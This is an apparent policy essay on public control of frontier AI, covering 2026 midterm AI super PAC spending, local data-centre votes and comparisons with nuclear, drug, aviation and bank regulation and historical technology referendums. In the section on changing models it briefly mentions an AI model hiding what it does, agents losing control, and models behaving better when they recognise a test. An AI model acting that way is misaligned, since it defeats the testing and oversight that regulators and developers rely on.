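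Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records favouring faster AI adoption. Interpreting that figure requires the equivalent share among Republicans who kept their seats. If 13 in every 15 of them had similar records, a pro-AI record made no difference to who lost. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, leaving Democrats with less to attack.

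Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, and groups favouring lighter regulation spent $27.9 million.

| Groups | Main backers | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
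| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The industry's largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". According to Gage, official records show the network spent $3.2 million on her, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

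That claim goes too far. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the simplest explanation of the table is that Democrats won and Republicans lost whoever paid for their advertising. Public First's results support this, since it backed AI safety in both parties and did well in only one. The results do show that money couldn't protect the industry's candidates in a bad year for their party. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) finds the same for a larger group that includes cryptocurrency super PACs, which had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November.

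The two best-known networks also got much of their money from people and companies with a stake in frontier AI. Brockman helps run OpenAI, and Anthropic paid for much of the campaign for stricter rules. Amodei gave another $1 million of his own to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). So even when AI policy reached the voters, developers and their leaders funded a good part of the campaigning on both sides.

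### Where residents can refuse

Local votes on data centres are a much cleaner test, because in each one the people who would live with the result voted on a single subject. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 votes held on 3 November. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

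Some of these votes are binding. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a data centre ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put financial and operational limits on large data centre companies that want tax breaks. A ban the company can't veto is at L3 on the scale from consultation to binding decision, higher than any consultation an AI developer has held about its models. Unlike a council, voters can also refuse a data centre for any reason, including fear of superintelligence.

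The places that voted were not typical, since measures usually reach the ballot where some people are already angry. But opposition is widespread. Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which most Republicans did too.

Residents' reasons for objecting are less clear. They mention electricity bills, water and noise, and some would presumably be happy to see the same building go up in another state. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard a broader concern. In a discussion reported by Mills, he said people felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". If he is right, some of them were using the only vote available to object to the pace of AI. But an adviser's impression is weak evidence for that, and nothing on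 the ballot papers could confirm it.

A company that one town refuses can still build elsewhere, but statewide limits would be harder to avoid, particularly in Texas, where many companies want to build. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat there, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that may cost Texas $3.3 billion, although US senators don't vote on state taxes. A moratorium, like a refused permit, would mostly affect later models.

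### Failed representation or weak demand

Austin argues that a handful of officials have substituted their own preferences for the public's. Trump refused a slowdown that most Americans want, and 67% disapprove of how he handles AI. His election gives him the authority to refuse, but the opposition didn't offer a clear alternative to voters who wanted slower frontier development. When Newsweek scored every member of Congress, the average Republican and the average Democrat scored similarly on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% prefer the Republicans.

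The opposite reading is that politicians have judged their voters correctly. People want many things from a government, and a government that gave them all equal weight would neglect what people care about most. If only one voter in a hundred chooses a candidate based on AI policy, a president who thinks faster AI development will make the country richer can ignore the polls on AI and lose few votes. Voters who rank the economy first may not want him to change course.

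The evidence favours a mixture of the two. Opinion looks fairly solid, since it is lopsided, is shared by people in both parties and barely changed over a turbulent summer. It is a weak reason to vote for one candidate over another, but people can still want a policy that doesn't decide their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

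Low public priority also helps organised groups. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on subjects few voters follow, and loses much of that advantage once a subject becomes prominent. Data centres became prominent in 2026, and Mills reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, both grew more sceptical of new ones as the election approached. The speed of frontier training has had no comparable effect on candidates, perhaps because training runs, unlike data centres, are not visible to the public.

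A national referendum on pace would probably be much closer than 40 to 1. Its opponents would have more money than the supporters of a local data centre, and they would raise competition with China. The new Congress can test opinion more easily with a bill requiring independent safety standards. Trump could veto it, and an override would take two thirds of both houses. Many Republicans would then have to decide whether they feared the president more than the voters, who have so far seldom punished anyone over AI.

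## How reactors, medicines and aircraft win approval

Congress has precedents for independent safety standards. No American company may build a nuclear reactor, sell a new medicine or deliver a new type of airliner until a federal agency has accepted its evidence that the product is safe enough. Amodei calls cars, aircraft and drugs the best comparison for today's frontier models, although he thinks later models may need stricter control, closer to that for nuclear weapons material. Cars fit the comparison less well, because American carmakers certify their own models and the government steps in afterwards, mainly through recalls.

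### Reactors

A company that wants to build a reactor has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five commissioners the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* sets out the traditional route:

1. The company submits a safety report on the design, the site and how the plant would cope with hypothetical accidents, along with a study of its environmental effects.
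2. NRC staff hold a public meeting near the site, review everything from earthquake risk to emergency plans, and publish their findings.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, gives the commissioners its own opinion.
4. The NRC grants or refuses a construction permit.
5. The company submits its final design and operating procedures and goes through a second review for an operating licence.

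A company can instead apply for a single licence to build and operate a reactor, but it may start the reactor only after inspections and tests confirm that it built what the NRC approved.

The company has to prove throughout that the reactor is safe, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse at either stage. Opponents can request a formal hearing, traditionally before a lawyer and two technical experts. According to the NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings*, they must first show that the decision will affect them, ordinarily within 60 days of the official notice. A family living near the site can probably show this, but someone three states away who dislikes nuclear power probably can't.

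TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned a 27-month review and finished it in 18 months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The commissioners authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, and the NRC's *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years* (2026) calls it the first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade. TerraPower still needs an operating licence before it can run the plant. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026), that licence will require far more detail on how the reactor's parts work together and what operators will do if something goes wrong.

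Congress has required a hearing on every reactor construction permit since 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, also had to promote nuclear power, and Congress worried that it was licensing reactors without enough openness. In 1974 Congress abolished that agency, giving regulation to the new NRC and promotion to a separate body whose work the Department of Energy now does. Washington has recently done the opposite with AI. The federal testing centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, combines promotion with safety standards.

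### The push for faster reactor licences

Trump thinks the NRC became far too cautious. His executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, May 2025) points out that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Of the reactors the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order accuses the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the pollution and other harm that other energy sources cause. It also notes that the NRC bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review brings in more money. Licensing explains only part of the decline, since high interest rates, weak growth in electricity demand and construction overruns also ended many projects.

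The order allows at most 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and enforces that deadline by capping the NRC's hourly fees. To meet the deadline, the NRC has changed three of the checks on its staff's work.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved its mandatory hearing from the end of the review to about 30 days after it accepts an application. The commissioners used to hold this hearing to confirm that the staff had reviewed the application properly, and the public couldn't take part. Residents can now speak at the hearing, but they do so before the staff have reached any findings. The commissioners no longer formally check the finished review, a step the NRC considers unnecessary. The NRC adopted the change without asking for public comment.

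Contested hearings often took years, but most should now finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). They will start while the NRC's staff are still reviewing the application, so objectors may have to argue their case without the staff's full findings. A rule that the NRC announced in November would also have its advisory committee concentrate on novel designs and the most important safety issues (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*). A much larger, 553-page rewrite of the licensing rules has been at the proposal stage since the summer (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

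The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says Trump's orders have "compromised the political independence" of the NRC, partly by making it submit new rules to the White House. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects this, saying that the agency makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). But Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025, which gives the others a reason to be careful about refusing him.

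It could take a very long time to find out whether faster reviews are worse. Suppose each of the 94 American reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and weaker reviews doubled that chance. That would add about one serious accident every 106 years, on average. When disasters are this rare, regulators can't wait for accident figures, so they have to judge a new procedure by the quality of its reviews.

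### Medicines

Until 1938 an American company could sell a medicine without showing the government that it was safe. In 1937 a Tennessee firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sold a new drug. If the FDA raised no objection, normally within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

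The sedative thalidomide showed how risky that rule was. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its evidence was incomplete. Elsewhere, mostly in Europe, it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. A drug could no longer reach the market just because a reviewer was too busy to act. OpenAI's blueprint for AI testing is closer to the 1938 law, since a developer could release its model if government testers missed their deadline. The blueprint is weaker than that law in one respect, because it wouldn't let the government refuse a release, whereas the FDA could refuse a drug.

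The company pays for the trials and has to prove its case at each stage:

| Stage | What the company does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals | The FDA has 30 days to block the first human trial |
| Phase 1 | Gives it to roughly 20 to 100 people to study safety and dose | The FDA or an ethics board |
| Phase 2 | Tests it on up to several hundred patients to see if it works | The FDA or an ethics board |
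| Phase 3 | Usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients | The FDA or an ethics board |
| Application | Submits the results | The FDA can refuse approval |
| After approval | Reports side effects | The FDA can require warnings or withdraw approval |

The FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts on a difficult decision. The committee normally meets in public and sets aside time for anyone who wants to speak, but its votes don't bind the agency. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after its advisers voted overwhelmingly that the evidence for the drug was inadequate.

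The public has difficulty challenging an approval in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a case against the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it didn't prescribe the drug and couldn't show that the FDA's decisions had injured them. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory process, with most of that time spent on trials.

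### Did deadlines make drugs less safe?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted targets for faster decisions. It later promised to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

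*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that FDA approvals bunched up just before the agency's review deadlines. The odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been small or very large.

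The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he was right, the drugs approved at other times were unusual and may have been safer for reasons unrelated to haste.

Carpenter admitted some mistakes but said the FDA's records contained errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures, in which 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem later. That is about 13 drugs, so moving two or three of them to the group approved at other times could change the result noticeably.

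In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the work over a longer period and again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and safety warnings. They also compared similar drugs, to reduce the chance that difficult cases explained the difference. They argue that officials can be blamed for a missed deadline at once, while a bad approval may take years to come to light. Reviewers who run short of time may therefore skimp on the last parts of the job, such as the wording of warnings and plans for managing a drug's risks.

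These studies observed past decisions, so they can't prove that the deadlines caused the harm, but they are still a warning against giving AI testers a fixed deadline. Drugs aren't approved automatically when the FDA misses a target date, yet its reviewers seem to have felt pressure anyway. AI testers would feel much more pressure if a model were released automatically when their report was late.

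### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose head the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. The FAA decides which safety rules apply. If the design has a feature that the rules don't cover, the agency can write special conditions for it, usually after inviting public comment. The manufacturer then has to show through calculations, laboratory tests and test flights that the aircraft meets every rule. A production certificate covers the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

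A new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years to certify, and a new version of an existing type usually takes three to five. The public can comment on general rules and special conditions, but future passengers have no right to a hearing on a particular aircraft.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so Congress lets it delegate. At Boeing, a unit of company employees checks and approves much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft better than outsiders could, but they depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and a long delay can cost Boeing a lot of money.

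### Airbus and the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In the summer of 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbuses. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because it could deliver that plane years sooner than a new one. Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the pilots needed simulator training.

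The new engines were bigger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training didn't know about that change when they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

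On 8 March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the 737's existing certificate. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes it as the 12th derivative of the original 737. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 (JURIST, 2020, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*). On both flights MCAS acted on a false reading and repeatedly forced the nose down.

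The FAA had a chance to prevent the second crash. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded its MAXs the day after the second crash, and the United States did the same two days after that.

After investigating for 18 months, the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). JURIST lists production pressures among the five main factors in the staff's final report.

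Competition with Airbus is a good explanation for Boeing's choice of an old design, its hurry and its resistance to extra training. It is a weaker one for the single sensor, because a second would have cost little compared with the whole project. Airbus was also under pressure from Boeing, yet had no comparable disaster with the A320neo. So the race gave Boeing a strong motive to take risks, and the regulator failed to catch the risks Boeing took. This is more worrying for frontier AI than the race models alone, because aviation already had the kind of agency that Amodei wants to create.

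In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but reformed it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers. It can't delegate the approval of a new critical system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS, and managers who interfere with the employees working for the FAA can be fined.

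In February 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight, a group of experts created by the reform found that Boeing's system still left room for retaliation against those employees. The FAA, which had issued the MAX's airworthiness certificates itself since 2019, nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing some of them in September 2025.

### Banks and brokers

AI companies also like to cite finance, where regulators watch a firm continuously instead of approving each product. Federal examiners work full time at the largest American banks. They can read internal documents, demand changes and recommend penalties, and their agencies can remove a bank's executives. A bank can't send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic could send away its embedded evaluators. Banking law also makes senior examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised, which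 partly addresses Karpf's worry about evaluators taking jobs at the company they watch.

Examiners with strong powers can still hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved criticisms from the Federal Reserve. The Fed concluded in its own review that its supervisors had failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Examination reports are also confidential, so the bank's customers couldn't have read the warnings.

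The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, which writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or ban them. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934 after the stock market crash. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its directors. By law, most firms that deal in shares with the public have to join FINRA. The planned AI authority would answer to no public body, and developers could decline to take part.

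### The four tests compared

| System | Authorisation | Inclusion | Contestability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Congress gave the NRC its powers | A public hearing on each new plant | Affected people can request a formal hearing and go to court | The NRC can shut a plant; the president has dismissed a commissioner |
| Medicines | Congress gave the FDA its powers | Public comment at advisory meetings, if the FDA holds one | Companies can appeal; others must show an injury to sue | The FDA can withdraw a drug; Congress can question its officials |
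| Aircraft | Congress gave the FAA its powers and lets it delegate them | Comment on rules, but no hearing on each aircraft | Few routes for passengers before a crash | The FAA can ground a fleet; Congress can investigate both sides |
| Finance | Congress empowered the bank regulators and the SEC | Comment on rules; bank examinations are secret | Firms can appeal; customers mostly can't | Regulators can fine firms and remove executives |
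| Frontier AI | Founders, boards and trustees decide | Company consultations, mostly on chatbots' behaviour | Lawsuits, without a legal safety standard for models | Fines for breaking disclosure rules; the EU can restrict sales |

The older systems do best on authorisation. Experts make nearly all the decisions, and nobody asks voters whether a particular drug should go on sale. But the experts apply laws that elected representatives passed and can change. This arrangement is much closer to the democratic administration that Himmelreich prefers than to Landemore's citizens' assemblies.

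Inclusion is less consistent, and it doesn't extend to people outside the United States. Both MAX crashes happened in countries whose citizens can't vote for Congress and whose regulators had largely relied on the FAA's judgement. People outside the United States are in a similar position with American AI models, although a model can put them at risk even if they never use it.

The agencies also step in at different stages. A company needs permission before it starts building a reactor or gives a drug to the first volunteer. For an aircraft, the strictest check comes before it carries paying passengers. A reactor-style rule for AI would require approval before a large training run. A drug-style rule might require it before AI agents could reach the internet or employees could use the model at work. Amodei proposed an aircraft-style rule in June, while the internal controls he asked for in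 November are closer to the rules for drugs.

### The cost of delay

Approval systems can do harm by keeping good products from people who need them. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Some of the missing drugs would have saved lives, and the patients who died without them never knew it. But when the FDA reviewed roughly 3,400 products it had let through between 1938 and 1962, it found about 30% of them ineffective, so the drop in new drugs overstates the harm the law did.

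Agencies can also speed up when the public demands it. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to protest against slow approvals. Four years later the agency began approving some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, provided that companies kept studying them.

Delay would be a bigger problem for AI because rivals are so close behind one another. If a ten-month review of GPT-6 Astra, on the FDA's timetable, had started in August 2026, when OpenAI realised how dangerous the model might be, it would end in June 2027. That is seven months after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The best Chinese open model is only about three months behind, so by then anyone might be able to download an equally capable model that nobody had reviewed.

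This argument is strong against a ten-month review but not against a six-week one, which is how long Anthropic has chosen to delay its next training run. Amodei worries that the FDA will be too slow for the drugs that AI helps to invent, and wants it to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments. Someone can consistently ask for an approval system for AI while trying to speed up the one for medicines, but he is then admitting that such a system can stay in place after the conditions it was designed for have changed.

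### Capture

The MAX is probably the best example of the regulatory capture Sacks warned about, but there are others. Drug companies' fees pay for most of the FDA's work on medicines. The NRC's predecessor had a legal duty to promote reactors. The imbalance between regulators and companies would be worse in AI, because a few companies have nearly all the relevant expertise and can pay staff several times what a government can.

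The objection about capture applies at least as strongly to the alternatives, because without an agency, developers check themselves or choose who checks them. Legislatures have found partial remedies, such as the 1974 split, the waiting period for bank examiners and the 2020 limits on delegation. But none of these protects an agency from the president, and the NRC's recent experience suggests that political pressure could now weaken a regulator faster than industry could.

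### Models that keep changing

An aircraft stays much the same for years after certification, whereas a developer can update an AI model every few weeks. If every update needed a full review, companies would release fewer security fixes as well as fewer new abilities. If small updates were exempt, officials would have to decide what counts as small. Boeing presented the MAX as another version of a familiar aircraft, and some of the responsible officials didn't know about its most dangerous change. An AI developer could also describe a model as a minor upgrade even though the model had learned to hide what it was doing.

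Regulators could license the developer as well as the model, much as a production certificate covers a factory. They would approve the company's test environments, monitoring and security, then inspect them without warning. They would review an individual model only if it crossed a threshold in a standard set of tests. This would be quicker than reviewing every model, but it depends on those tests measuring the right things.

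That dependence is the most serious difficulty. Engineers can say what "safe enough" means for an airliner. Any given failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure from a given cause about every 67 years. Reactor designers estimate the yearly chance of damage to the core, and drug companies compare treated patients with untreated ones.

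Nobody can yet produce a comparable figure for losing control of an AI model. An outsider can't turn the 80 or more losses of control in California's complaint into a rate without knowing how many hours OpenAI's agents ran. A rate measured in tests could also be too low, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

A numerical risk limit wouldn't be enough by itself. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so the system didn't have to meet the standard of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators of all these technologies also began with crude measures. The FDA judged the safety of drugs for 24 years before Congress made it require evidence from well-controlled studies that they worked. An AI agency could begin with things it can check now, such as whether every test run is monitored and whether a company can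 stop its agents within a minute. It could refuse permission on those grounds long before anyone agreed on the probability of a catastrophe.

### Laws written after disasters

Congress passed many of these laws after people had died or lost their savings. A poisoned medicine led to the 1938 drug law, and thalidomide led to the 1962 one. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and Congress created the FAA's forerunner two years later. It created the SEC after the 1929 stock market crash, and it tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers after 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A disaster makes a danger visible and gives politicians a reason to defy an industry that had been winning the argument. But laws passed this way come too late for the first victims, which is hard to accept for a technology whose worst accident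 might be too large to learn from.

Reactors are a partial exception. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and required them to get licences, years before any of them ran a commercial plant. Lawmakers knew about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so they didn't need a reactor accident to persuade them. The government already controlled the fuel and owned most of the knowledge, and no existing industry stood to lose sales. Congress has neither advantage with frontier AI, since private companies own the models and more than a billion people already use their products.

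## When the public has set the pace of a technology

Agencies like the FDA apply laws that legislatures pass, but in a few cases voters or their elected representatives have decided directly whether a particular technology should go ahead. A city council did this for gene splicing, the US Congress for a supersonic airliner, Austria's voters for a nuclear power station and the British Parliament for research on embryos. In 1950 President Truman made a similar decision about the hydrogen bomb, but kept the public out of it.

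### Scientists pause their own research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying a gene from, for example, a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments, and they did.

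About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match the precautions to the danger of each experiment and to postpone a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, and bound anyone with an NIH grant, but not private companies.

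Asilomar is the best precedent for developers who want to pace themselves, because competing researchers did stop. Its critics object to who took part. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes an open letter to the participants in which Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, insisted that the public had to be involved. The participants discussed how the research should proceed, but not whether it should. The political scientist Herbert Gottweis argues that the system of graded precautions could accommodate criticism while keeping molecular biologists in charge. Congress never regulated the recombinant DNA technique.

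The criticism is right about who held power, but it doesn't show that the scientists chose badly. Within a few years many biologists thought their early fears had been exaggerated, and no epidemic followed. AI developers would find Asilomar hard to copy. Most of the researchers then were academics who depended on the same public funder, which could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

### The Cambridge panel

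While the NIH was finishing its guidelines, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard's public notice ran in the classified section of a local newspaper and didn't mention recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from an article in another paper and called hearings. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

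After the second hearing, in July 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Some later histories say the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, and *A Controversy On Tape* gives its length as six months, probably because the council extended it. The council also appointed nine residents to study the danger. They included physicians and clerical workers but no laboratory researchers. The panel met for five months and cross-examined experts from both sides.

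In January 1977 the panel recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions. The Harvard Crimson reported that Matthew Meselson and George Wald, Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, were both impressed by the panel's work. The council wrote the recommendations into law, banned P4 research and created a committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

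The decision made some research harder. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

Historians disagree about how much the Cambridge rules mattered afterwards. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the panel, thought national events soon overtook the local debate. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the biotechnology industry. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it found that Cambridge had already settled an argument that neighbouring towns might still have. Somerville's aldermen then refused another company a permit. By 2024, ninety Boston-area communities had their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

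But Biogen's advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and those universities would have drawn companies to Cambridge anyway. In California, Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for regulation, and the industry grew quickly there too. So strict local rules didn't prevent the industry's growth, but they may not have caused it.

### Congress and the supersonic airliner

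In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and the Soviet Union would build the Tu-144. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s, compares the decision to the arms race. Officials seemed to know the technology was premature, but felt they couldn't escape international competition.

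The aircraft's main problem was the sonic boom, which people would hear along the whole route. In 1964 the government exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. At the end, 73% of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained. Boeing's design then grew to more than twice its planned weight, which made the expected boom louder.

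President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner programme in 1969. One concluded that the foreign threat that had prompted the programme wasn't materialising, and the other recommended ending government support. Nixon kept both confidential and continued the programme. Meanwhile William Shurcliff, a physicist working mostly from home in his spare time, had built a citizens' league of about 4,000 members. He sent newspapers maps of the areas that would hear the sonic booms.

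The Senate voted 52–41 in December 1970 to end funding for the supersonic aircraft, but House and Senate negotiators restored it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). After a compromise kept the project going until March, the House voted 215–204 against more money (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. supersonic project set-back*). The House had just made it easier to record how each member voted on amendments, so voters could see who had supported the aircraft. The Senate also voted against the funding, 51–46, on 24 March. Time's *The Congress* reports that 17 Republicans voted against their own president.

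In May the House changed its mind and approved the money. The Senate removed it again by 58 to 37, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* (1971), ending the project after nearly $1 billion of spending. *The Supersonic Transport* gives most of the credit to public opposition, because bad technical reviews alone had never stopped the project. The weak business case surely helped, since members of Congress could oppose the aircraft without believing that they were giving up a valuable industry. They were right, as airlines flew only 14 Concordes and retired the last one in 2003.

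### Austria's finished power station

Austria had built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when it asked voters whether to switch it on. The main parties, the unions and the employers had supported the plant, and for years hardly anyone objected. In 1976 the government organised public debates to reassure people, but opponents filled the halls and used the television coverage to spread their case. The conservative People's Party then withdrew its support for opening the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, didn't want his party to take sole responsibility, so he called a referendum.

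On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, on a turnout of 64%. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. In Vorarlberg, where people had already campaigned against a Swiss plant just across the border, 84% voted no, while Vienna voted yes. Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The owners kept Zwentendorf ready to start until 1985, and the plant's *After the Referendum* puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

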